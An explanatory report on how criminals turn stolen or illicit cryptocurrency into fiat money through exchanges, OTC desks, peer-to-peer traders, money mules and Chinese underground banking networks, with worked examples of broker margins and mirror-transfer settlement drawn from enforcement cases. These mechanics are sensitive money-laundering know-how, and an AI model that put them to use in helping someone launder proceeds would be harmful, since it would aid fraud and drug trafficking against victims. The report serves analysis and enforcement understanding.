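# Converting illicit cryptocurrency to cash through OTC brokers and underground banking

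## Why turning cryptocurrency into cash takes a buyer

Cryptocurrency is digital money that a network of computers tracks in a shared record, with no bank in charge. Hackers steal it, ransomware gangs demand it and fraudsters persuade victims to send it. Most of them eventually want to exchange it for fiat money, which is state-issued currency such as dollars, pesos or renminbi, held as banknotes or bank balances. Any person or business that gives fiat money in return for cryptocurrency is an off-ramp, or cash-out point. Some off-ramps are large licensed exchanges. Others are over-the-counter (OTC) brokers, who deal directly with a client at an agreed price, away from an exchange's public order book. Off-ramps also include peer-to-peer (P2P) traders, who are individuals trading with each other, and underground bankers, who take in money in one place and pay it out in another without a licence.

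According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, criminals still launder far less through digital assets than through fiat money and other older methods. But when a crime begins on the blockchain, such as the hack of an exchange, the proceeds may be mostly cryptocurrency.

### How people hold and move coins

The shared ledger, or blockchain, lists payments between addresses, which work roughly like account numbers. Every address has a private key, a secret number that lets its holder spend the cryptocurrency at that address. To make a payment, the holder uses wallet software to sign a transaction with the key and send it to the network, which checks the signature and adds the transaction to the ledger. The network checks nothing else about the payer, so a thief who has copied the key can empty the address just as its owner could.

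*The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025), a survey of laundering methods, distinguishes custodial from non-custodial wallets. With a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange keeps the keys for its customers. With a non-custodial wallet, which official documents usually call "unhosted", users keep the keys themselves. Anyone can create a non-custodial wallet without applying or giving a name, and it costs almost nothing. The software typically starts from a phrase of 12 or 24 words, which encodes a random seed, and derives from it as many keys and addresses as the user wants.

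Bitcoin's price fluctuates, so it is an awkward way to hold money that will soon be converted to dollars. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to hold its price at one unit of a currency, usually the dollar. USDT, issued by the company Tether, appears most often in laundering cases. The issuer takes in fiat money, creates matching tokens, and promises to pay the money back when the tokens are returned. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) that stablecoins had a combined value of $316 billion in October 2025, more than 90% of it in dollar-backed tokens.

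### How tracing ties coins to a crime

On most blockchains anyone can look up every transfer, with its amount, its time and the addresses at both ends, so a theft leaves a public trail. In *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to follow such trails from thefts on the Ethereum blockchain between 2018 and 2022. It starts from the few addresses that public sources have flagged as holding the loot, finds every address that received money from them, and checks these recipients against a library of labels. Recipients without a label become suspects, and the algorithm traces their transfers in the same way. A branch of the trail ends when it reaches an exchange or other service, because a service mixes the coins of many customers. The resulting data set has more than 160,000 addresses.

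The method treats any account that receives money from a laundering account as another laundering account, until the money reaches a service. This is a sensible guess, but it would also include the account of an innocent person who sold something to the thief. A trace of this kind gives investigators leads, but they still have to prove who controlled an address.

Commercial tracing firms also group addresses by probable owner. In *A Tale of Two Markets*, Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022) worked with one such firm on 7,321 Bitcoin addresses that had received about $101 million in ransoms, and they describe two of its rules. The first, common-input ownership, groups addresses that fund the same payment, because somebody had to sign for all of them and they probably belong together. The second assigns change addresses to the payer, because a Bitcoin payment often leaves a remainder that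 goes back to a fresh address the payer controls. The firm's staff also collect data from cryptocurrency services, and its software scrapes forums and other websites for addresses that somebody has linked to a real-world owner.

Investigators who trace and group addresses still need information from outside the blockchain to put names to them, chiefly from companies that know their customers. According to Sarkhosh and colleagues, exchanges hold names, identity documents, internet addresses, device fingerprints and activity logs, all of which investigators can obtain through legal process. Once a traced coin reaches such a company, investigators can link the public ledger to a private customer file. Coins that tracing links to a crime are called tainted. A business may refuse or freeze them, and other buyers may take them only at a discount. Because the ledger is permanent, coins can become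 tainted years after a payment, when somebody identifies an old address.

### The coins only change hands

Converting cryptocurrency to cash is an exchange between two owners. When a thief sells 100,000 USDT for dollars, the USDT move to the buyer's address, and the thief receives dollars that the buyer already had in a bank account or as banknotes. Anyone cashing out therefore has to find a counterparty, someone who has cash and is willing to trade it for cryptocurrency.

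Oosthoek and colleagues divide a ransom payment into six steps. The victim decides to pay, negotiates with the attacker, buys bitcoin with fiat money at an exchange, and sends the bitcoin. The attacker then passes it through various services and cashes out. The victim's dollars stay with whoever sold the bitcoin in the third step, so the attacker needs to get dollars from someone else who is willing to take the bitcoin and who may never have heard of the victim.

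Redeeming a stablecoin with its issuer comes closest to an exception. The issuer pays out a dollar and removes the token from circulation, but it is still a counterparty giving up fiat money. FATF notes that issuers typically redeem only for their primary customers, mostly exchanges and institutions that have passed identity checks. Other holders of USDT have to sell it to someone else with fiat money, and may find that the issuer has frozen it.

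Decentralised exchanges are programs on a blockchain that trade one token for another from a pool supplied by users, without anyone having to attend to the trade. The pool can hold only what exists on a blockchain, so it cannot hold banknotes or bank balances, which are entries in a bank's books. A thief can therefore use these programs to exchange any coin for almost any other, but not for dollars in a bank account.

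### When the buyer is a regulated exchange

An honest seller would go to a large exchange, which has many buyers and will send the proceeds to a bank. Someone selling stolen coins can sell in the same market, but on worse terms.

The first obstacle is "know your customer", or KYC, a financial business's legal duty to establish who its customers are. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) describes financial institutions that use artificial intelligence to review identity documents, examine device and login signals, and look for deepfakes during live video checks. When a customer deposits cryptocurrency, screening software compares the sending address, and the earlier addresses the coins passed through, with databases of known crimes. FATF (2026), in its annual update on cryptocurrency rules, recommends that exchanges combine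 KYC and wallet screening with blacklists and the ability to freeze and block. An exchange that finds a match can hold the coins, block the account and report the customer to the authorities. The thief then loses the money and leaves the exchange with a name, or at least a face, a device and bank account details.

FATF recounts a French case in which a customer of an exchange operating in France received money from online casinos that take cryptocurrency, quickly converted it into stablecoins, and then withdrew it as fiat money to several bank accounts. The exchange noticed that the gambling did not fit the customer's profile or declared income and that the conversions had no economic purpose. It reported the transactions to Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, though it seems to have paid out first. Even so, the authorities gained an identified customer and a list of bank accounts,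 which they could not have obtained from the ledger alone.

Exchanges don't work like this everywhere. The "Travel Rule" requires them to collect and pass on the identities of sender and recipient, much as banks do for wire transfers. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had written the rule into law, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. Some offshore exchanges lower their identity requirements to attract customers, and some trade through accounts at larger, licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary retail users.

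For a holder of criminal coins, exchanges offer the best price but also the greatest risk of losing everything, so other buyers can charge high fees. The U.S. Treasury reports that criminals often turn stablecoins into fiat money through scattered networks of OTC brokers in third countries, who can earn substantial fees. Many of these brokers then sell the coins through exchanges, using proxy accounts (accounts in other people's names) or choosing exchanges with weak controls. The coins therefore often still pass through an exchange, but the broker supplies a person whose name is on the account and who will bear the risk.

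FATF adds that unlicensed OTC brokers typically demand stablecoins. That makes sense, since a broker who must find his own buyer does not want the price to fall before he sells.

Transfers directly between two unhosted wallets fall outside the reporting system because no business with a duty to report takes part. In the FATF survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that gave a rating called P2P transactions high-risk. Only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess data on the P2P market, and FATF's own attempt to measure it failed because companies' data differed widely. The high-risk ratings may well be right, but they currently rest more on judgement than on data.

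### Where the three stages of laundering fit badly

Textbooks divide money laundering into placement, layering and integration. Placement brings the proceeds of crime into the financial system, as when a drug dealer deposits cash in a bank. Layering moves the money through a series of transactions to hide where it came from. Integration returns it to the ordinary economy as property or apparent income.

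The three-stage scheme of placement, layering and integration suits cash crime, where placement is the dangerous step. Sarkhosh and colleagues note that cryptocurrency thieves may skip placement and go straight to layering, since the proceeds are already inside the crypto system. Lin and colleagues keep the three terms but redefine them. They represent a theft as (*P*, *L*, *I*, *T*): the placement addresses *P* where the stolen funds first sit, the layering addresses *L* they pass through, the integration addresses *I* where they gather for cashing out, and the transactions *T* involved. Since the addresses in *I* usually belong to exchanges and other services, integration in this model ends when the coins reach the buyer, even though the seller has yet to receive any money.

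If the buyer pays in banknotes, the thief has a pile of unexplained cash, just as the drug dealer did at the start. Placement, which had seemed unnecessary, is then needed after layering.

The stages also differ in how much human labour they need. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. According to FATF, they moved the funds through mixers (services that pool many people's coins to obscure the trail), bridges between blockchains, and more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. Scripts presumably handled most of these transfers, since there were too many wallets to operate by hand. FATF now warns that criminals may also use artificial intelligence to automate the design of such flows, though it has not measured whether they do.

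The fiat side of the exchange still depends on people. A bank account is opened for a person or a company, and someone has to answer for it. Someone also has to count and carry banknotes. The U.S. Treasury says fiat money is "often required to buy goods and services". Some sellers accept cryptocurrency directly, but in most places a thief who wants to pay rent or wages still has to exchange it for fiat money.

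### From theft to spendable money

The table lists the links in order. Its last column describes practice so far, not what is possible in principle.

| Link | What has to happen | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone obtains a private key, exploits a flaw in a program or deceives a victim | People, with software doing part of the work |
| Layering | The coins move through many addresses, services and blockchains | Software can do it |
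| Swap | The coins become a stablecoin that brokers will take | Software can do it |
| Finding a buyer | A holder of fiat money agrees to a price and accepts the risk | A person or a company on the buying side |
| Delivery of the coins | The seller signs a transfer to the buyer | Software can do it |
| Receipt of fiat money | A bank account receives a payment, or someone takes the banknotes | A person, or a company with people behind it |
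| Spending | Someone uses the money and, if asked, explains where it came from | A person, directly or through a company |

Finding a buyer is the least clear-cut of these. A program can write messages and compare quotes, so in principle it could handle the seller's side of the bargaining, but the buyer's side needs a human as long as the fiat money belongs to people and companies who must decide whether a stranger's coins are worth the trouble.

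## Over-the-counter desks and peer-to-peer traders

OTC brokers and P2P traders buy coins to resell them and profit from the difference in price. Much of this trade is legitimate. For example, an investment fund selling $10 million of bitcoin might ask a desk for a single price for the whole amount, because selling on an exchange's public order book could push the price down. Stolen coins can be sold through the same steps.

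### How a broker makes money

The client tells the broker how many coins he wants to sell, and the broker quotes a price. A broker who both buys and sells coins buys at a lower price than he sells, and the difference is his spread. To honour both prices, he needs a stock of coins and a stock of fiat money. Each purchase leaves him with more coins and less money, so he also needs customers who want coins, such as importers who pay suppliers in USDT or savers who distrust their own currency. If he can't find enough of them, he has to sell through an exchange. Some brokers hold no stock and match buyers with sellers for a commission, but they must find both at about the same time.

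In a hypothetical trade, USDT is trading at $1.00, and a broker buys at $0.990 and sells at $1.003. A client sells the broker 200,000 USDT, and two days later the broker sells them to an importer.

| Step | Dollars | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Broker buys from the client at $0.990 | −198,000 | +200,000 |
| Broker sells to the importer at $1.003 | +200,600 | −200,000 |
| Bank and network fees | −100 | 0 |
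| Interest on $198,000 for two days, at 10% a year | −108 | 0 |
| Broker's margin | +2,392 | 0 |

The broker has earned about 1.2% on his money in two days. If the coins had been bitcoin, a 1.2% fall in price over those two days would have erased his profit.

Some real brokers charge less. Maximilien de Hoop Cartier, who ran an unlicensed OTC business through shell companies in the United States, helped launder more than $470 million and kept about $2.36 million in commission, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *French National Sentenced To Eight Years In Prison* (2026). His commission was about half a percent, or roughly $1,000 on a trade the size of the invented one.

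A broker who resells quickly needs only a small inventory. Jorge Figueira, a Venezuelan in Miami, laundered money for drug traffickers and sanctioned clients, and a US judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison in November 2026. A wallet linked to his network received more than $1 billion in USDT, sent out matching amounts and almost never held a significant balance, according to Infobae's *Un venezolano de Miami lavó más de USD 1.000 millones para narcotraficantes* (2026). Prosecutors called this pattern characteristic of laundering. But an honest dealer who resold coins as quickly would have a similar wallet, so the pattern is stronger evidence of quick resale than of laundering.

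### Who performs first

The coins in the trade move on a blockchain, and the fiat money moves through a bank or from hand to hand. A program on a blockchain can link two coin transfers so that both happen or neither does, but it cannot do this when one side is a bank transfer or cash. One party therefore has to send first and trust the other to follow.

In the invented trade, a broker who pays first and never receives the coins loses $198,000. He gains $2,392 on a good trade, so he needs 83 good trades to earn that back. If *g* is the gain on a good trade, *L* the loss on a failed one and *p* the chance of failure, the broker breaks even when *p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*), which here is about 1.2%. If he paid strangers first and one in 80 cheated him, he would lose money on average.

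The client usually sends the coins first, at least when a stranger is selling. The FBI made seven undercover transactions with Figueira's network, totalling $330,000, at fees ranging from under 1% to 10%. In the later ones, an FBI source arranged USDT payments directly with Figueira, and the matching dollars reached FBI accounts within hours. Until the money arrives, the client has neither the coins nor the cash, and a criminal client can hardly go to the police if it never comes.

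An honest client can still be defrauded. In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader in Brasília agreed to sell USDT to a man who posed as a Spanish businessman and said he needed millions of dollars' worth each week to pay Chinese suppliers. The trader was to collect cash dollars at an exchange house in Paraguay, with a 2% profit. They began with a test transfer of 100 USDT, which showed only that the address worked. The trader then sent 1.5 million USDT, and the buyer broke off contact and left the country. Police froze about 1 million USDT with help from Tether. Tarde's *Colombiano rouba R$ 7 milhões de investidor brasileiro de criptomoedas* reports that the buyer was convicted and can still appeal.

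Brokers and clients who cannot go to court depend on introductions and reputation, and the swindler faked both. He reached the trader through the trader's own circle, including his accountant, and met people at an expensive barbershop.

### Desks that check and desks that don't

A lawful desk checks its clients and their coins much as an exchange does, and it also asks large sellers how they got their coins. In most countries it also needs a licence or registration. The checks take time and drive away some customers, and a desk that skips them can serve customers whom other desks turn away.

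Chainalysis, which sells blockchain tracing software, described informal desks in a chapter on Chinese-language laundering networks that Asia Times carried in January 2026. These desks are unregulated, do not verify customers, and help people evade China's limits on moving money abroad. Many advertise "clean" coins at above-market prices. Buyers presumably pay extra because they fear that an exchange or issuer will freeze coins linked to crime.

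The chapter casts doubt on whether the coins are clean, because the dealers who advertise them also trade regularly with services that Chainalysis has identified as launderers. Regular trading is harder to explain as an accident than a single trade, since anyone who buys from the public will eventually buy some tainted coins. However, outsiders have to take Chainalysis's identifications largely on trust. According to the chapter, OTC services also collect many small deposits and send them out in bulk to fewer wallets. This pattern is consistent with laundering, but also with any business that buys retail and sells wholesale.

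Even investigators who meet a desk's operator can find it hard to tell which of the two kinds it is. In April 2021 a court issued warrants to seize three accounts of Cartier's companies, which had received about $937,000 in drug money from an undercover police account. Cartier and his lawyer then met federal agents and prosecutors to ask for the money back. He admitted moving money without a licence and telling his banks he was in the software business. But he also falsely claimed to have KYC procedures and a pending licence application, and he handed over forged business records. The authorities returned part of the money, and he stayed in business until his arrest in February 2024.

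### Accounts inside an exchange

When a broker sells his surplus coins at a large exchange, the exchange checks his identity but has no record of the client who sold him the coins. Compliance officers call this a nested account because one dealer's business operates inside another's.

Nesting can be legitimate. An exchange may knowingly accept a broker as a business customer and examine how he vets his own clients, much as a large bank does before it handles payments for a small foreign one. The exchange doesn't make this check when the broker opens the account as a private individual, as some brokers in the FATF and Treasury reports do, because its staff believe the coins and profits are his own.

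Wallet screening can still flag the coins, because it does not need the seller's name. But the exchange cannot identify the seller from its own records. Investigators have to get the name from the broker, who may have kept no records or may live in a country that won't compel him to produce them.

US prosecutors have charged Wu Huihui, a Chinese OTC trader, with trading without a licence on a US-based exchange. They allege that he made more than 1,500 trades for American customers, worth over $800,000 in total (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged*, 2023). The average trade was about $530, closer to what a street money-changer handles than an investment desk. Prosecutors did not say whether the exchange knew who his customers were.

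Figueira's network added another layer by sending coins to "liquidity providers", firms or dealers who exchanged them for dollars. The dollars then went to his bank accounts and on to the final recipient. Minuto30's *Con transferencias a Colombia*, citing the court documents, reports that most of the money entering his accounts came from cryptocurrency trading platforms. A bank in that position sees a trading platform paying a company, while the platform sees a customer selling coins. Neither has the drug trafficker on file, and each may reasonably assume that the other has done its checks.

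### Peer-to-peer trades and frozen bank accounts

A P2P trader does a broker's work on a smaller scale, often through a platform that matches buyers and sellers. The seller posts an offer with a price and the payment methods he will take. When a buyer accepts, the platform locks the seller's coins in escrow so that neither side can move them. The buyer sends fiat money directly to the seller, usually by bank transfer or a payment app. Once the seller confirms that the money has arrived, the platform releases the coins to the buyer. If they disagree, the platform's staff review the evidence and decide who gets the coins.

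Escrow protects the buyer from a seller who takes the money and disappears, and the seller from a buyer who never pays. But it covers only the coins, and its protection ends when the platform releases them. After that, a bank or the police can still freeze the money in the seller's account, while the buyer can send the coins anywhere within minutes.

Traders in China have had bank accounts frozen after buyers paid them with the proceeds of crime. Suppose a fraudster persuades a pensioner to transfer 50,000 yuan to an account the fraudster controls, then uses the money to buy USDT from a P2P trader. The pensioner goes to the police, who trace the payment through the banks to the trader, and the bank freezes the trader's account. The trader may have known nothing about the fraud, and the freeze may cover money unrelated to it. If he earns half a percent, he made 250 yuan on the sale and would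 need 200 more like it to replace the 50,000. Because China bans most dealings in cryptocurrency, he is also in a weak position to contest the freeze.

Launderers have a steady supply of accounts for such payments. Chainalysis research published in Asia Times describes Chinese-language advertisements that recruit people to rent out their bank accounts, digital wallets and exchange accounts for receiving and forwarding fraud proceeds. The advertisements warn recruits that they will bear all the legal consequences and financial losses if the authorities step in. Other dealers stress that money must move fast to escape a freeze, and offer cursory advice to customers whose accounts a bank has already restricted. These dealers evidently regard freezes as part of the business, but their advertisements can't show how often freezes happen or how many of the account holders are innocent.

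This gives a thief a second way to lose the money. Tracing software may link the USDT he sells to a hack, and bank records may link the yuan he receives to somebody else's fraud. A broker with dozens of accounts can keep operating after losing one, but a thief who sells through his only account can lose everything in it and be identified by the police.

### What people did that software did not

Software already handles the coin side of laundering well. According to the same Chainalysis chapter, services that specialise in tainted coins cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes in the last quarter of 2025, and several let customers make swaps without any staff. Networks that depend on rented bank accounts worked much less regularly because their recruits had to process payments by hand as they came in. The criminal cases show much the same division between automated coin transfers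 and manual bank payments.

Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, two Chinese nationals, are the earliest example. US prosecutors unsealed their indictment on 2 March 2020 (Setzer, 2020, *Chinese Nationals Indicted in Alleged North Korean Cryptocurrency Hack*), and the US Treasury sanctioned both men the same day. North Korean hackers had stolen nearly $250 million from an exchange in 2018. The hackers passed the coins through hundreds of automated transactions and opened accounts at several exchanges with false identity papers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*. Tian and Li allegedly laundered more than $100 million between December 2017 and April 2019, most of it from exchange hacks. They moved it for a fee through their own accounts and others linked to them.

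Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement why hackers who could deceive several exchanges would pay two middlemen. The most likely reason is that an exchange account in a false name works for swapping coins, but dollars or yuan can only be withdrawn to a bank account, where somebody has to pass another check and answer questions later. Tian and Li supplied accounts and an established business. They also took the legal risk, and American prosecutors indicted them both.

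The United States sanctioned the traders Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man in April 2023, together with Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of a North Korean bank. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*, Wu converted millions of dollars' worth of stolen cryptocurrency into fiat money for North Korean hackers in 2021. Cheng, in Hong Kong, worked with Wu to pay companies in exchange for cryptocurrency, and used front companies, which exist mainly to hide who is paying, so that North Koreans could get past banks' controls and reach the US financial system.

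Prosecutors say Sim gave instructions to a go-between, known only by an online name, who recruited Wu and Cheng to find the front companies and arrange payments in US dollars. Those companies then bought goods for North Korea, including tobacco and communications equipment. The North Korean government therefore received its value as merchandise and didn't need to collect banknotes or run an account in its own name. Moving the coins was easier than finding companies whose banks would accept that they had a reason to pay a tobacco supplier. As of the Justice Department's 2023 public account, the charges against Wu, Cheng and Sim were only allegations.

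On 21 October 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced one of Cartier's Colombian partners, a cryptocurrency broker, to more than 13 years in prison for his part in laundering $14.5 million of USDT. He had pleaded guilty, Brush (2026) reported for Law360. The IRS's *Purported member of the Cartier family and five Colombian nationals charged* (2024) summarises the 2024 charges, in which prosecutors set out how the network worked. Between May and November 2023, members turned drug proceeds into USDT and sent the coins to the United States. Cartier converted them to dollars and wired the money to shell companies in Colombia run by other members, and the network then withdrew it in local currency.

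A program could have sent those USDT anywhere within minutes, but every other step required someone to deal with an institution or another criminal. Cartier alone opened more than a dozen accounts at US banks, told each bank that his companies developed software, and forged contracts and invoices to support the claim. A capable program could perhaps have produced the invoices, but it could not have attended the 2021 meeting with a lawyer as the companies' owner and left with part of the money.

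The laundering service AudiA6 was more automated. Police in Georgia arrested two alleged administrators on 10 June 2026, and investigators suspect the service of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, much of it for ransomware gangs. Customers sent stolen coins to the operators' wallets and got "cleaned" funds back in about an hour, less a commission of 3% to 10%, according to *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The returned funds were probably still cryptocurrency, since the operators advertised a mixing service, although Eurojust describes the process as cashing out. If so, customers who wanted euros had to sell the coins elsewhere.

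Even this service relied on exchange accounts in the names of money mules, people who let criminals use their identity or account, knowingly or not. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to such accounts, some stolen and some purchased. Many of the accounts were connected to Russian-speaking intermediaries recruited for the job. An exchange that hosts a nested account at least knows the broker, but these exchanges knew only the mule, who might never have heard of AudiA6.

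Polish police arrested a Ukrainian national in September 2025 and found others in the group through his devices, according to *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*, a Europol statement republished by the inspector general of the US deposit insurer (FDIC OIG). At the stated rates, the commissions would have totaled between €10 million and €34 million. The authorities froze or seized less than €800,000 in cryptocurrency, along with more than 80 vehicles and several properties, so the operators had apparently converted a fair amount of their income into physical assets.

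In December 2026, police in Belgrade detained two Russian citizens on suspicion of running Seva, an exchange platform that paid out cash. The Associated Press (2026) reported that they would face extradition proceedings to Germany. The sums are uncertain. 444's *Orosz kriptobátyuskákat fogott el a szerb rendőrség Belgrádban* (2026) gives the Serbian interior ministry's estimate that about €272 million was laundered. Infobae's *Serbia detuvo a dos ciudadanos rusos sospechosos de liderar una red* (2026) reports that German authorities counted more than $620 million in bitcoin transactions alone and froze over €270 million in assets. The figure for frozen assets is so close to the Serbian estimate of laundered money that the two may have been confused.

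Seva relied on a network of agents who exchanged coins, arranged bank transfers and withdrew cash in Russia, the European Union and the United States. In Prague, police arrested two men, aged 55 and 70, whom they accuse of handling fraud proceeds through the platform. The men had tens of thousands of euros in cash, 30 mobile phones and more than 150 bank cards. The suspects' flat in Belgrade held only about $22,000 in cash and a similar amount in cryptocurrency. This is little for a business of that size and is consistent with brokers who pass on other people's money rather than hold it. Seva also had to instruct its agents and track what they owed, and investigators now have its detailed accounts and about 12 million chat messages. German authorities say these records have already helped them identify clients.

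## Underground banking and the trade in cartel dollars

Seva's operators had to track what their agents in different countries owed one another, and underground bankers have kept such accounts for centuries. In hawala, common in South Asia and the Middle East, and in the Chinese *fei qian* ("flying money"), a customer gives money to a broker in one place, and a second broker pays out the same value in another. No money travels between the brokers. The first now owes the second, and they can leave the debt open while later customers add to it or reduce it.

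The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the part of the U.S. Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In an advisory to banks, FinCEN (2025) calls these arrangements informal value transfer systems. They are not illegal in themselves, and people also use them to send money to relatives. But a business that moves money in the United States generally has to register with FinCEN, and the Chinese networks that launder drug cash there do not.

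### Two brokers and two pools of money

Suppose that Ana, a broker in Chicago, keeps a pool of dollars, and Bruno, a broker in Guadalajara, keeps a pool of pesos. To keep things simple, count both pools in dollars and leave out fees. In one month, customers give Ana an amount *X* for Bruno to pay out in Mexico, and other customers give Bruno an amount *Y* for Ana to pay out in Chicago. Each pool changes by receipts minus payouts:

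- Ana's pool changes by *X* − *Y*.
- Bruno's pool changes by *Y* − *X*.

The two changes add up to zero because each broker pays out what the other takes in. If *X* and *Y* are both $500,000, each pool ends the month where it began and neither broker owes anything. They have moved $1 million for their customers without any money crossing the border. If *Y* is only $420,000, Ana has $80,000 more than at the start, Bruno has $80,000 less, and she owes him that amount.

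US investigators call the two payments behind each order a mirror transfer. Each payment stays inside one country, but together they have the same effect as a cross-border payment. A bank that handles one of them records only a domestic payment. According to FinCEN, the parties at the two ends often don't know about each other. To connect the payments, investigators therefore need the brokers' ledger, their messages or a cooperating witness.

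If Bruno began with $300,000 worth of pesos and loses $80,000 every month while he waits to be repaid, he will run out in the fourth month. Like the OTC brokers, he can't sue, so he extends credit only to people he trusts. FinCEN describes the Chinese networks as compartmentalised groups held together by relationships of trust, with little hierarchy.

### Settling the remainder

Ana can pay Bruno in goods. She buys phones in Chicago and ships them to Guadalajara, where he sells them and keeps the pesos. Her pool falls by $80,000 and his rises by roughly the same amount. The phones cross the border with customs papers, and an officer who inspects them will find real phones.

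Traffickers used a related method in Laredo, Texas. EIN Presswire's *Two Mexican Nationals Sentenced for Roles in Black Market Peso Exchange*, which reproduces a Justice Department release, describes couriers who collected drug cash in many US cities and moved it to Laredo. Shop owners there accepted it as payment for merchandise that Mexican businesses had ordered. The businesses then paid pesos in Mexico to people or accounts linked to the cartels. A judge sentenced two of the organisers to 55 months in prison each.

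Gabriel Arturo Castillo pleaded guilty in 2026 to laundering millions of dollars in much the same way, and the Justice Department says the shops included perfume sellers. In Ana and Bruno's terms, the Mexican businesses supplied *Y*. They had pesos in Mexico and needed dollars in Texas, while the traffickers had the reverse problem.

Chinese networks also trade in goods. According to FinCEN's advisory, their recruits buy phones, cars and designer handbags in the United States, and the networks resell them there or export them to Mexico, China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Sometimes the networks ship the goods to cartel-owned companies instead of paying the cartel in pesos.

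FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, a study of suspicious activity reports published with the advisory, describes a suspected network reported by one financial institution. The network included electronics companies and thousands of Chinese nationals who bought electronics and gift cards in bulk. Between 2019 and 2024, the buyers made more than seven million credit card charges worth over $6 billion. The companies repaid them in cash, cheques and transfers, plus a fee.

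Cryptocurrency is a quicker way to settle. Ana buys 80,000 USDT and sends it to Bruno, who receives it within minutes and can use it to buy pesos. But the transfer is public, unlike an entry in the brokers' own books.

Finally, Ana can have someone carry banknotes to Mexico, which is slow and exposes the whole sum to seizure. These networks still smuggle cash. According to the Justice Department, three people who pleaded guilty in Virginia had laundered drug money across the United States, China and Mexico through casinos, front companies, bank accounts and bulk cash smuggling.

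### Dollars, pesos and renminbi

Cartels sell drugs in the United States and want much of the money in Mexico. For a broker who serves them, *X* is large every month. His partner in Mexico runs out of pesos unless the broker finds customers who want to move money the other way. Mexican importers of American goods are one such group. Chinese brokers found more customers like these by adding a third country.

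FinCEN's advisory describes the trade. A Chinese money laundering network (CMLN) in the United States takes a cartel's dollars, and its partners in Mexico pay the cartel in pesos almost at once, less a small fee. The network then uses social media and personal contacts to find Chinese citizens or businesses who want dollars outside China. A buyer transfers renminbi, plus a large fee, from a bank account in China to an account that an operator there controls. The network then makes the dollars available to the buyer in the United States, usually after passing the cash through American banks.

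By this point the network has fewer pesos in Mexico and more renminbi in China. To restore the balance, the operator in China sells renminbi to Mexican or Chinese importers in Mexico who do business in China. The importers pay in pesos in Mexico, and the network can use those pesos to pay a cartel again.

The table shows a hypothetical $1 million moving through the three pools, at round exchange rates of 18 pesos and 7 yuan (the unit of renminbi) to the dollar. The cartel pays a 2% fee, the Chinese buyer pays 10% above the market rate, and the importer gets a 1% discount for buying renminbi this way.

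| Step | Dollars in the US | Pesos in Mexico | Yuan in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cartel hands over cash | +1,000,000 | | |
| The network pays the cartel | | −17,640,000 | |
| The Chinese buyer pays for the dollars | | | +7,700,000 |
| The Chinese buyer receives the dollars | −1,000,000 | | |
| The network pays the importer's supplier | | | −7,700,000 |
| The importer pays for the yuan | | +19,602,000 | |
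| **Change in the pool** | **0** | **+1,962,000** | **0** |

The dollar and renminbi pools return to their starting balances, and the peso pool has grown by the equivalent of $109,000, before expenses. No payment crossed a border. The trade works because the cartel wants to move money from the United States to Mexico, the importer from Mexico to China, and the Chinese buyer from China to the United States. These transfers form a ring, so equal amounts cancel out, just as two equal payments in opposite directions do.

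In practice the amounts rarely match. If importers want only 6 million of the 7.7 million yuan, the rest stays in China while the peso pool shrinks, and the network has to find more importers or settle another way. The order of the steps can also vary. A network that pays the cartel immediately advances its own pesos and recovers them only after finding a Chinese buyer and an importer.

Some customers may not know that they are receiving criminal proceeds. When banks asked people about money that had appeared in their accounts, some said they had paid a service to get around rules that stopped them from moving their savings out of China. FinCEN calls this explanation partly true. The savings had stayed in China, and the network had paid the customers with drug money or other criminal proceeds.

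### Why the cartel pays so little

The fees can be written as shares of the cartel's cash. Let *c* be the cartel's fee, *b* the Chinese buyer's fee, *d* the importer's discount and *k* the network's expenses, such as payments to couriers and account holders. For each dollar of cash, the network earns

(1 + *b*)(1 − *d*) − (1 − *c*) − *k*.

With expenses of 4%, the network in the example earns 6.9 cents on the dollar (1.10 × 0.99 − 0.98 − 0.04), or $69,000 on the cartel's $1 million. If the Chinese buyer paid no fee, the network would lose $30,000 on the same trade and would have to charge the cartel 5% to break even. With the buyer's 10% fee, it could pay the cartel $1,049,000 in pesos for the $1 million and still break even.

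Real brokers have no reason to charge so little, but they can charge less than launderers whose only income is the cartel's fee. FinCEN says these networks typically charge less than other professional launderers because most of their revenue comes from selling the cash to Chinese citizens at a high rate. It calls the cartel's fee "nominal" and the buyer's "significant", but gives no percentages.

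The deal is also safer for cartels because the networks carry much of the risk of moving and banking the cash, and are willing to absorb losses. If police seized the hypothetical $1 million after the network had paid the cartel, the network would lose $980,000 worth of pesos and need the profit from more than 14 other deals to recover. A launderer who earned only a small fee from the cartel could hardly offer such terms, so the Chinese buyer's payment in effect covers the cartel's risk.

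### Currency rules on both sides

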